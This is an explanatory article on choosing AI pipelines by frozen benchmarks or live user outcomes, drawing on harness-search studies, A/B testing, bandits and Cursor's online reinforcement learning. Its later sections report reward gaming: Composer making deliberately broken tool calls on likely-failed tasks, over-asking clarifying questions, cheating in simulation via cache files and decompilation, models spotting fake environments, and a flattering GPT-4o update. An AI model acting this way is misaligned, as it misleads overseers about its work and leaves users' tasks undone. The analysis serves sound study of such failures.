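# Selecting AI pipelines on frozen benchmarks or on live outcomes

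## What it means to select an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is a system that combines one or more AI models with written instructions (prompts), outside tools and ordinary control code to carry out a task. In a customer-support assistant, for example, one model sorts the incoming message, a search component finds relevant help articles, another model drafts the reply, and a payment tool issues the refund. Developers usually try many versions of a pipeline before choosing one, and some now use an automatic search to do both. The search chooses by a score, which can come from a fixed set of test cases or from what happens when real people use each version.

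Unlike fixed test cases, people may change because of the pipeline they use. They may learn to ask better questions, or they may give up asking.

### The terms

An AI *pipeline* is also called a compound AI system, among other names. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, defines this as a system that tackles a task with several interacting components, and describes it as a graph. Each node performs one operation, such as a model call or a document search, and passes its output along links to other nodes. Links can switch on or off depending on the query, so a support assistant may handle a refund request and a password reset through different nodes. Nodes have numerical settings, such as a model's weights, and text settings, such as its prompt. An optimization method can change these settings, and some methods can also change the graph.

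A *candidate* is one version of a pipeline under comparison. The support assistant with a reworded refund prompt is a different candidate from the assistant with the old prompt, even if nothing else differs. Engineers take this quite literally. The search in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) gives every candidate its own directory and configuration, and files it with its ancestry, outputs, scores and failures. (A harness is the part of a pipeline that surrounds the model: prompts, tools, control code.)

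The *outer loop* is the process that proposes candidate pipelines, scores them and keeps the best, as opposed to the work a pipeline does on one task, such as answering one ticket. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop at ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software. One of its benchmarks consists of 103 IT-service workflows, such as logging incidents, updating records and managing user accounts. The loop edited the harness, not the model, and kept an edit only if the score improved. After 12 accepted edits, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 23.3% to 43.7%. The newer GPT-5.5, on a higher reasoning setting but with the default harness, scored 37.8%. The loop had used part of the benchmark while choosing edits, and the gain was 22.0 points on those tasks and 15.1 on tasks it had never used. Even the smaller gain is about as large as the gap between GPT-5.4's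 starting score and GPT-5.5's score, so the edits an outer loop keeps can matter as much as the choice of model.

A *frozen benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules that no candidate's deployment can change. Lee and colleagues write the usual goal of pipeline optimization in just this form:

max over Φ of (1/N) Σᵢ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

Φ is the pipeline, q₁ to q_N are the N test queries, mᵢ is whatever the scorer needs to know about query i (the right answer, for example), and μ is the scoring rule. The queries and the rule stay fixed while Φ varies. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a common example, a customer-support suite with test tasks for refunds, cancellations and escalations, which a team can run without real users. The test cases may still come from real use, as they do in the internal suite that Cursor, which makes an AI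 code editor, built from its engineers' working sessions. Such a suite counts as frozen as long as the pipelines being compared cannot change it.

A *live outcome* is something a team measures after real use, such as a resolved ticket, a kept code edit or a returning user. Cursor's "Keep Rate", for example, measures how much of the agent's code users keep. Support firms count resolutions, but these can be defined in different ways. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, a glossary page from a seller of support software, distinguishes a "hard" resolution, where the customer usually has to confirm that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Soft resolutions can therefore include customers who gave up as well as those who were satisfied.

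An *A/B test* is a randomized experiment that gives different users different versions and compares the results. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes how the company deploys two or more harness variants side by side and compares them on real usage, because even the best benchmarks only approximate it. According to Anthropic, an A/B test takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only what the team is willing to deploy. Randomization makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't keep them alike once the versions begin to affect users.

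*Influence* is a change that a pipeline causes in its users or environment and that alters its later scores, whether or not the change is welcome or intended. For example, a navigation app might send thousands of drivers down the same side street and slow it down, so that the app must then predict traffic it caused. A search over pipelines will favour influence if there is an *incentive* for it. A behaviour has an incentive, in the sense used here, when it raises the score used to select candidates, even if the pipeline doesn't want anything.

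The choice between frozen and live scores matters because an outer loop keeps whatever raises the score, regardless of why it rose. A live score can rise because the pipeline works better or because the users have changed, and an average over users does not show which. Frozen cases rule out the second cause because their users cannot change. But much of the value of a support assistant or a tutor also comes from changing people, and a frozen score does not measure that.

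### Bounded services and the optimizer at system level

Writers on AI safety worried about optimization over the outside world long before anyone ran outer loops on helpdesk software, but they mostly pictured a single superintelligent agent with its own goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead described Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI systems provide services that each perform a bounded task, and high-level services employ lower-level ones. In his account, general intelligence belongs to the whole pool of services, including the service of developing new ones, so no single system has to contain it. His standard example is language translation, a task that takes in text, produces text, and then ends. A translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of history or chemistry and still only translate.

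One might expect strong optimization to spoil this. Drexler argues that it tends to help, provided that the objective has the right shape. If a task is bounded in space, time and scope, then remote and long-term effects add nothing to the score, and nothing pushes the system to produce them. If the objective also charges for resources and for side effects on people, more optimization means fewer unwanted consequences. Optimizing a system for a bounded task is then itself a bounded task, so an outer loop is one more service. Nor do the services add up to a single agent by default, since a collection of rational agents need not maximize any common goal, and some of them may have the job of criticizing the others. (He makes a related case about advice, that optimizing it need not mean optimizing for its acceptance.)

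The proviso holds for a loop that scores translations against reference translations. It fails if the loop instead scores the whole support assistant, with its search, drafting model and refund tool, on whether customers come back next month. The score then measures effects on customers over several weeks, which are no longer remote by-products. Even if every component remains a modest service with a modest task, the loop will keep whichever arrangement of them brings the most customers back. The system as a whole is then again optimized for an outcome in the world. Inspecting the modules would not reveal this, because the optimization happens in the selection.

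Drexler allows for this. He sees no clear boundary between utility maximization and "reactive behaviors shaped by blind evolution", and he asks for more study of agent-like behaviour that might emerge from coupled services. He also expects seductive services that harm the people who welcome them, and he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. The services model also doesn't settle how developers should select pipelines. Drexler wants extensive testing before deployment, but his list of development services also includes assessing user feedback and upgrading in light of experience.

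Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the architecture could still lead to a single optimizer. He says something has to combine the bounded modules for each new task, and that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and long periods to work in, so it could be a dangerous goal-directed system. He also expects firms to remove people from the process for efficiency, until one consolidated system has an instruction like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

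An outer loop on live outcomes is a much weaker optimizer than Ngo's overseer. A typical run in *Meta-Harness* (2026) scores only about 60 candidates over 20 rounds, and a loop can only keep what something has proposed, so the claim should stay at "may". But candidates are no longer proposed blindly. In *Meta-Harness*, a coding agent reads the earlier candidates' code and logs and works out why they failed. An agent like this with the logs of a live helpdesk will soon find that hard tickets lower the average, and it could then propose pipelines that reduce the number of hard tickets without solving more of them.

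### A helpdesk with four candidates

In an invented example, a helpdesk team must choose among four candidate pipelines. Of every 1,000 tickets, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The frozen benchmark is a stored copy of 1,000 tickets with this mix. The live score is the share of arriving tickets that a candidate solves.

| Candidate | What it does | Frozen score | Live tickets (easy + hard) | Solved live | Live score |
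|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves 90% of easy and 40% of hard tickets | 80% | 800 + 200 | 800 | 80% |
| B | Answers as A does, but makes contact so tiresome that half the people with hard tickets give up | 80% | 800 + 100 | 760 | 84.4% |
| C | Solves 90% of easy and 55% of hard tickets | 83% | 800 + 200 | 830 | 83% |
| D | Answers as A does, and teaches users to describe faults, so that half the hard tickets become easy | 80% | 900 + 100 | 850 | 85% |

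A solves 720 easy tickets and 80 hard ones. C solves the same 720 easy tickets and 110 hard ones. B solves 720 easy tickets but receives only 100 hard ones and solves 40 of them, for a total of 760 out of 900. D solves 810 of 900 easy tickets and 40 of 100 hard ones.

If the team uses the frozen score, it picks C. A, B and D get the same frozen score because they give identical answers on stored tickets. On the live score, D, the harmful candidate, comes first, and B, the welcome one, comes second. Both beat C, even though C is the only pipeline that answers hard tickets better than A.

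B helps 40 fewer people than A but scores 4.4 points higher, because removing any group of tickets that a pipeline solves less often than its average raises that average. The effect does not depend on an extreme assumption. B overtakes C once about 35% of the people with hard tickets give up, and D overtakes C once 30% of the hard tickets become easy.

A better metric would help only if somebody knows that the 100 people are missing. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a page from Fin, which sells AI support agents, advises buyers to ask which queries are in the denominator. With those people in the denominator, B drops to 76%, the worst of the four. But if they never wrote in, the helpdesk has no record of them. If they opened a chat and walked away, a "soft" definition of resolution counts them as successes, and B rises to 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, ahead of D (assuming that everyone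 else with an unsolved problem asks for more help).

Suppose instead that D's lessons were so good that half the people with hard faults fixed them on their own and never sent a ticket. The helpdesk would then receive 900 tickets and solve 760, the same as B. The team could not tell from these numbers whether the missing customers were pleased or fed up.

With all four candidates in the pool, live selection happens to give the right answer, because D actually does solve the most tickets. Without D, live selection gives B, which solves 70 fewer tickets per thousand than C. Frozen selection gives C in both cases, which means 20 fewer solved tickets per thousand when D is available. The difference between 70 and 20 means little, because the numbers are invented and others could reverse it.

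The frozen score in the table neither rewards nor penalizes B for driving people away. B ties with A and D, so if C were not there, a random tie-break could deploy B. The frozen score also leaves out D's benefit to users. How much is lost by not selecting D?

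## How selection on a frozen benchmark works

The helpdesk team needed only one comparison of its four candidates. An automatic search writes its own candidates and repeats the comparison dozens of times, always on the same stored cases. Research groups published several such searches in 2026, all with similar steps.

### One search from start to finish

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, tuned the harness of an assistant agent for GAIA2, a benchmark that simulates people's smartphones, with their calendars, files and taxi bookings. The model inside the agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same throughout. The search went like this:

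1. The researchers fixed the cases and the scorer. They set aside 75 tasks from one simulated person for training, 65 from a second person for development, and 300 from three more people for the final test. A separate AI model, also fixed, judged from the final state of each run whether the task had succeeded.
2. The current candidate attempted six training tasks, and the system stored a full record of each attempt.
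3. A coding agent read the records alongside the harness code and looked for the cause of each failure. In one task the assistant had booked a van on the basis of a past ride. It had overlooked a second past ride that fitted the request equally well, so it never asked the user which one they meant.
4. The coding agent wrote an edit. For the taxi task it added a tool that searches past rides by date and place. It had no access to the scoring code or the benchmark data.
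5. The edited candidate attempted the same six tasks again.
6. If it solved more of them than before, it went on to the 65 development tasks. If not, the edit got no further. Either way the agent noted what it had learned, and it could combine parts of any earlier candidates to build the next one.
7. At the end the search returned the candidate with the highest development score. The researchers ran it on the 300 test tasks and changed nothing afterwards.

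The search went through 51 candidates, 21 of which reached the development tasks. The default harness solved 53.0% of the test tasks, and the selected one solved 62.0%.

Much of that gain comes from step 6, because six tasks are too few to show whether an edit helps in general. In the twentieth round, the search attached a new rule to a tool that the assistant uses constantly, and the development score fell to 33.8%. The search then went back to its thirteenth candidate, which had scored 67.7%, and continued from there. When Park and colleagues removed the development tasks and the agent's notes on past edits, the search ended at 50.6% on the test tasks, lower than the score without any search.

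### The objective

The survey formula given earlier leaves out where the queries come from and how many pipelines the search really compares. Let D be a fixed distribution of cases, each a query q with its scoring information m. The quantity that a developer cares about is the expected score of pipeline Φ on a new case:

J(Φ) = E[ μ(Φ(q), m) ], with (q, m) drawn from D

Nobody can compute this, so the search draws N cases once and selects

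Φ\* = argmax over Φ in V of (1/N) Σᵢ (1/R) Σᵣ μ(Φᵣ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

V is the set of candidates the search has tried. R is the number of times it runs each case, and Φᵣ(qᵢ) is the answer on run r. Repeats matter because the same pipeline can solve a case on one run and fail it on the next. In *HARNESSFLOW*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every case five times and split each benchmark once into search and test cases, using a fixed random seed.

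D does not depend on Φ, so two scores can differ only because the answers differ, or by chance. (The proof that this removes an incentive to influence users starts from here, and it needs further conditions.)

The maximum is taken over V, not over all possible pipelines, and V is small. Hong and colleagues allowed 15 new candidates per benchmark. Their search keeps a tree of every working harness so far. It usually refines one that scored well, but sometimes one that it has rarely tried to improve. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the average test score over six benchmarks rose from 58.6% to 69.5%. They repeated the search on three of the six with the larger GPT-5.4. The average gain on those three was 16.1 points with the small model and 9.4 with the large one, so a better model gains less from improving the harness.

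### What the search can edit

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that includes most of the usual edits. An office agent has to process equipment requests, keep each department within its budget and write back to the managers. It got 97.3% right with Google's large Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.0% with the much smaller Gemma 4 26B.

The search then adapted the harness to the small model. It replaced the general instructions in the prompt with a fixed plan and cut the list of tools to the ones the job needs. It also added a hook, a short script that runs whenever the agent calls a tool. The hook blocks the agent from sending the same message to the same person twice, because the small model tended to get stuck in a loop. The score rose to 98.3%, at 8% of the large model's cost. Across seven office tasks and three small models, 16 of the 21 combinations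 improved significantly. The gains were larger on tasks whose cases all follow much the same routine, so budget approval is a favourable example.

A search can also change the workflow, for instance by giving part of the job to a second agent with its own instructions or by adding a check before the final answer. Step limits, time limits and the rules for when a run may stop all count as control code.

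Editing text is the easiest option, and an unrestricted search does little else. When Park and colleagues lifted their restrictions on the kind of edit, 91.5% of the edits changed only wording. Text edits are also riskier than code edits. They repaired 58% of the failing tasks in their batch and broke 17% of the passing ones, while edits to executable code repaired 55% and broke 8%. This is probably because a sentence in the system prompt affects every case, while a repaired tool affects only the cases that use it.

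### Prompts alone and whole harnesses

GEPA, one of the better-known optimizers, edits only the prompt. It keeps a pool of prompts and picks one that does best on at least one training case, so a prompt with a poor average can still be picked if it solves a case the others cannot. A language model then reads the records of that prompt's runs and rewrites the prompt. Park and colleagues ran GEPA and the earlier Meta-Harness for comparison, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks. The table gives the share of unseen test tasks solved.

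| Harness | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 53.0% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| After GEPA | 54.6% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| After Meta-Harness | 53.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| After AutoSaddler | 62.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% |

On GAIA2, GEPA wrote 76 new prompts and accepted 18 of them, but the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated test runs. These figures come from a competing team, which probably knows its own method better than it knows GEPA. The Terminal-Bench results also cover only 40 test tasks, so a ten-point difference there is four tasks. The GAIA2 result seems more reliable, because a second, independent AutoSaddler search scored 58.6% on one test person's tasks, against 60.7% for the first search and 51.5% for the default harness. AutoSaddler's harness also raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model for which nobody had tuned it,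 from 30.0% to 35.6%, while GEPA's prompt raised it to 31.4%.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, let the search edit seven kinds of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, the control code between model and tools, reusable skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. They started with just one tool, for running shell commands, so that every later component had to be justified. For each edit, the editing agent had to name the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. The system checked these predictions in the next round and undid edits that had not worked.

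Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built harness, scored 71.9%. Lin and colleagues used all 89 tasks both to choose edits and to measure the result, so 77.0% is not a score on unseen tasks. They then ran the finished harness, without further tuning, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. It scored 75.6% against 75.2% for the bare starting harness, a difference of two tasks, but used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). Other models, and GPT-5.4 on other reasoning settings, gained between 2.3 and 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks used to choose the edits.

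A harness can also overfit, meaning that it suits the cases used in the search better than new ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESS COMPASS*, reran this method on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It gained 9.0 points on those tasks and 3.1 on the other 450. Their own method, which forbids edits that mention a specific task, gained 12.0 and 8.8 points, respectively.

The editing agent predicted which tasks it would fix much better than which it would break. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix did get fixed, five times the rate of random guessing. Of the tasks it marked as at risk, 11.8% broke, only twice the random rate. The new components also interfered with each other. When added to the starting harness one at a time, the new memory, tools and control code raised the score by a total of 11.1 points, but the complete harness raised it by 7.3. The new system prompt,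 79 lines of general advice on working carefully, lowered the score by 2.3 points when Lin and colleagues added it alone. That difference is about two tasks and may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that general advice helps.

### A search that found very little

*HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) reports on a search at the bank JPMorgan Chase, with a result close to zero. The harness, a Python version of Codex, had nine extras that developers could switch on or off. It ran GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, again on Terminal-Bench 2, and solved 15 of the 89 tasks with every extra off.

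They first tuned it by hand. With five extras, it solved 17 tasks. Then they added a published technique in which a second model call reviews the answer before the agent submits it, and the count fell to 13. Most of the reviewer's revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, although other developers had reported gains from the same technique with a stronger model. They replaced the reviewer with three other published techniques, and it solved 12. One of these shortened long tool outputs before the harness stored them, so later steps worked from incomplete text.

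HARBOR then automated the search with Bayesian optimization. The program fits a statistical model to the configurations it has scored, uses it to predict the scores of the others, and tries the one with the largest predicted gain for its cost. It rejects any configuration that looks likely to score clearly below the all-off baseline. To save money, it scores most candidates on a small subset of tasks. In a typical run it made 19 evaluations on 8 tasks each. At these pass rates a candidate would solve only one or two of the eight on average, so the search had very little data to learn from.

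HARBOR returned a configuration with two extras, which solved 17 tasks, the same as the best manual attempt. Sengupta and Wang stress that this beats the last manual version by five, but that was the worst manual version. The five HARBOR picks that they ran on the full benchmark solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks. The mean is 16.6, or 1.6 more than with every extra off. In the runs that scored 15 and 19, the extras never did anything, so these were in effect two more runs of the baseline, and one of them got the highest score in the project. Sengupta and Wang put the margin of error at three tasks either way, but the formula they name gives about six.

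They also see a large opportunity, because 81 of the 89 tasks were solved by at least one configuration, while the best manual version solved 17. But luck could produce the same gap. If every task had a 19% chance of success on every run, a dozen runs of one unchanged pipeline would solve about 81 tasks at least once. HARBOR did find two broken features that four rounds of manual tuning had missed, and that may have been its most useful result.

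### What can raise a frozen score

A candidate gains points when its answers to the stored cases satisfy the scoring rule. It could also gain points through tampering, so Lin and colleagues made the scorer and the model settings read-only. This prevented the editing agent from switching off the checks or increasing the model's reasoning time.

A frozen benchmark can score effects within a case, but normally not effects that carry over from one case to the next. In GAIA2, the assistant changes the calendar on the simulated phone, and the scorer checks the result. One of HARBOR's two selected extras was a memory that carries lessons from earlier tasks to later ones. Terminal-Bench runs each task in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a computer, and deletes it afterwards. The stored lessons were therefore gone before the next task began, and the memory could not improve the score, however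 good the lessons were. Sengupta and Wang later changed the setup so that the files survive. After that, a candidate's behaviour on one task could affect its score on another, even though the tasks stayed the same.

The test misses users' reactions, as it does the deleted files, which is why helpdesk candidates B and D tied with A on the stored tickets. A stored test set could separate the three candidates only if it also simulated how users react.

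The method also needs a way to score outputs, and Hong and colleagues limit theirs to tasks with an automatic grader. A grader that checks only the reply cannot measure whether the customer's printer still works a week later. Finding out whether a high score on the frozen benchmark predicts such results requires live data.

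## How selection on live outcomes works

A live test can show whether a customer's printer still works a week later, but only if real customers use every candidate. Customers are harder to get than stored tickets. A search can run the same 65 development tasks on each new harness, but once one version has solved a customer's problem, that customer can't test the next version on it.

Three methods select on live outcomes, and they automate different amounts of the outer loop. In an A/B test, people write the candidates, set the traffic split in advance and choose the winner. In adaptive testing, a program changes the split while the test runs. In online reinforcement learning, a program also produces the candidates by updating the model from users' reactions.

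### A/B tests and the price of a candidate

In the most common form of A/B test, each user gets the same version on every visit, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Otherwise a helpdesk customer could learn from one version how to describe faults and use that skill with the other.

How many users the test needs depends on the smallest difference, δ, that the team wants to detect. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a true difference of size δ. The number of users per version is then

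n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two conventions. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe this as a widely adopted rule of thumb in both universities and industry. If the outcome is yes or no and the success rate is p, the variance is p(1−p), so

n = 16p(1−p) / δ²

At a success rate of 80% and a difference of one percentage point, n is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01², or 25,600 users for each version. A helpdesk with 1,000 customers a day would need 51 days to compare two versions. Detecting a difference of half a point would take four times as long.

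Suppose the helpdesk wanted to run a search as large as Meta-Harness's, which scored about 60 candidates. Testing all 60 alongside the current version would take almost 1.6 million customers, or more than four years of traffic. Even if none of the 60 were better than the current version, one or two would probably look significantly better by luck, so the team would need a stricter threshold and still more customers. A team with this much traffic can test a handful of candidates, or test more and look only for large effects.

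A test that can detect only large effects favors some candidates over others. In the invented helpdesk, detecting that C solves three points more than A takes about 2,800 tickets per version. B drives people away, but detecting its 4.4-point lead takes only about 1,300, so a short test could detect B's lead and miss C's. Telling B from D, which teaches its users, would take about 67,000 tickets per version because their live scores are only 0.6 points apart.

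Large companies also have to ration their traffic. Spotify's *What is a Sample Size?* says that the company runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen in 2025. That is about nine per team, far fewer than the number of candidates in a typical harness search.

This is why live tests usually come late, when a team already has one promising idea. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations and dropped the idea because it made a negligible difference to quality. Besides counting how much code users keep, Cursor has a language model read each user's reply to the agent's first attempt. Moving on to the next feature counts in the agent's favour, and pasting in an error message counts against it. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality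 in Cursor*, says that Cursor looks for several measures to move together and doesn't optimize any single one. So a person still has to decide whether a mixed result is good enough.

### Adaptive testing

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending users to a version long after it has started to look bad. A *bandit* method moves users away from that version as the results come in. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the versions are called arms.) In Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, the program first splits a batch of users evenly. It then calculates from the results the probability that each version is best and divides the next batch in proportion to those probabilities.

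For example, suppose two versions each serve 100 people, and one succeeds 80 times and the other 85. If neither version was favored at the start, the second has about an 82% chance of being better, so the program gives it about 82% of the next batch. If its lead was luck, its share will probably shrink after that batch.

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used this method at Meta to choose among generated marketing messages. They combined it with an offline search, which worked in four steps:

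1. They trained a small language model as a ranker on the results of past A/B tests. It learned which of two messages had done better within the same test, because open rates from different campaigns aren't comparable.
2. A larger language model wrote five variants of a message that a person had written, and the ranker put them in order.
3. The larger model read the ordered list, worked out what the better variants had in common, and wrote five more.
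4. The ranker ordered all ten, and the top one went to a human reviewer. The system repeated this many times in parallel.

They stopped at one round of refinement because later rounds mostly fitted the messages to the first ranker's mistakes. In a separate check with larger rankers, they scored the refined messages with a second ranker, trained on experiments that the first had never seen. One round raised the second ranker's score by 0.355 over the first drafts, which is roughly a 57–59% chance of beating them. The gain fell to 0.221 after two rounds and 0.160 after three, while the first ranker's scores stayed about level.

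The main field test compared 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 refined by AI. Meta sent them to 5.1 million recipients in three batches and counted how many people opened them. Six AI versions had higher open rates than the best human version, and the best of the six beat it by 45.1%. The version the ranker placed first came 43rd by open rate, and the winning version was 19th on the ranker's list. None of the six AI versions that beat the best human one were in the ranker's top 10, but five were in its top 30.

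A team that had relied on the ranker to choose would have sent a message worse than the average human one. The ranker was still useful for deciding what to test. The result may slightly understate its accuracy, because every AI version in the test was already its first choice out of ten, and differences among top choices are harder to predict.

The 45.1% should be discounted somewhat as a comparison of AI with people, because the AI had 40 attempts and the people had 10. It is unlikely to be noise, though, because the best AI version also beat the best human one in two more campaigns, by 46.7% in a push notification with 13 versions and by 36.2% in an email with 32.

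Adaptive allocation played a fairly small part in finding better messages. Lee and colleagues simulated the experiment, treating the measured open rates as exact. With the ranker's top 30 AI versions and the 10 human ones, both Thompson sampling and an even split almost always found a version better than the best human message once they had about 10,000 recipients, because the messages differed so much. Thompson sampling's benefit was that fewer people got a weak message along the way. Over 100,000 recipients, its average open rate fell short of always sending the best version by 0.156 times the average human-written message's open rate, compared with 0.442 times for the even split.

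The outcome was whether people opened the email. A subject line can get an email opened by promising something that the email doesn't contain, and the test would count that as a success. The study doesn't report purchases, which are noisier and arrive later. Delay is a general problem for bandits, since an outcome that takes a month to observe can't inform tomorrow's batch. The ranker also learned from earlier opens, so whatever tempted people in old campaigns influences the offline step. The same would happen with a classifier trained to predict which users return.

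Thompson sampling in this form also assumes that each version has one fixed success rate, which is reasonable for a single email. But helpdesk candidate D needs time to teach its users, so it might look no better than A in the first batch and lose most of its traffic before the lessons take effect.

### Online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high reward become more likely. In the online form described here, the reward comes from what users do with the model's output. Each updated model is a new candidate that replaces the last one in live use.

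Cursor first used this on Tab, the feature of its code editor that suggests the developer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

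So the model does best to make a suggestion when p is above 25% and to stay silent otherwise. Training then follows the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation (the state of the user's code), a is the action, π is the probability that the model with weights θ takes that action, and R is the reward. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The formula holds only for actions from the model being updated, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new model and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

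The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If developers typed as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain was therefore in fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to encourage.

The formula also treats the distribution of situations as fixed. A suggestion gets credit for being accepted, but not for changing how the developer writes code next week. The deployed model may still cause such changes, which will then appear in the data for later updates.

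### The Composer cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how Cursor trains it on live use. A full cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
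2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the updated model on its frozen test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The frozen benchmark in step 4 is used to reject candidates, not to choose among them. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The tasks come from Cursor's own engineers, so a candidate that got worse at helping beginners with small scripts might well pass.

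Cursor, which makes Composer, reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased how often the agent's edits stayed in the user's code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency, the time users wait, by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Given Cursor's traffic, chance is probably not the main worry. It is harder to judge what the measures leave out. For example, the share of edits that stay will also rise if the model attempts fewer risky edits, as Composer did at one point.

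### Two ways the model gamed its reward

In the first trick, Composer learned to deliberately make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to do things like open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good result earns 1 and a bad one −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so a broken call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

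Helpdesk candidate B also gained by getting rid of the hard tickets. Cursor's problem was easier to fix because Cursor kept a record of every broken call and could add the missing cases back into the count.

In the second trick, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits, and the model couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking another question. According to the post, editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function until the editing rate was stable.

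Tab's reward also deliberately gives zero for doing nothing, because a developer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back still has the bug. A zero reward for doing nothing can be right in one product and a loophole in another, and the loophole is hard to spot before the model exploits it. A measure of total accepted work would have shown the drop sooner than an acceptance rate. GitHub reports both kinds of measure for its own completion model in *The road to better completions*, with 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

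### Cursor's case for training on real users

Jackson and colleagues make two arguments for live training. One is that it avoids the inaccuracies of simulated users. Coding models mostly learn in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions.

A later interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, gives some support for this. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says there that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then try tricks that it doesn't use in production. But he and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the training infrastructure, also describe the limits of live training. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the spread of results gives a precise signal, while a real user's request gets only one attempt. A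 failed live attempt also disrupts a customer's work, whereas a failed simulated one only wastes some computing time. And nobody will use a poor model long enough to train it, so live training can only improve a model that is already good.

The other argument is that cheating in simulation raises a model's score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report".

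Their own examples only partly support this, because they caught the question-asking through monitoring and don't mention complaints. Cheating is also easier to catch in simulation than the argument assumes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cheats from the simulated training of a model that The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates to 18 May. The task was to rebuild a feature missing from some code. In one case the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in the other it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside programming interface. Cursor found both cheats with automated monitoring tools, without any users. The announcement gives no new figures for live training.

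The argument works best for gaming that annoys people. A developer whose agent keeps failing to open files will complain or stop using it. But users have no reason to complain about behaviour that pleases them. Suppose Composer learned to describe a weak fix with great confidence. The developer might keep the code and thank the agent. Cursor's measures would record a kept edit and a satisfied reply, and the bug might turn up months later with no link back to the session. A general chatbot has had this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though its A/B tests had looked good.

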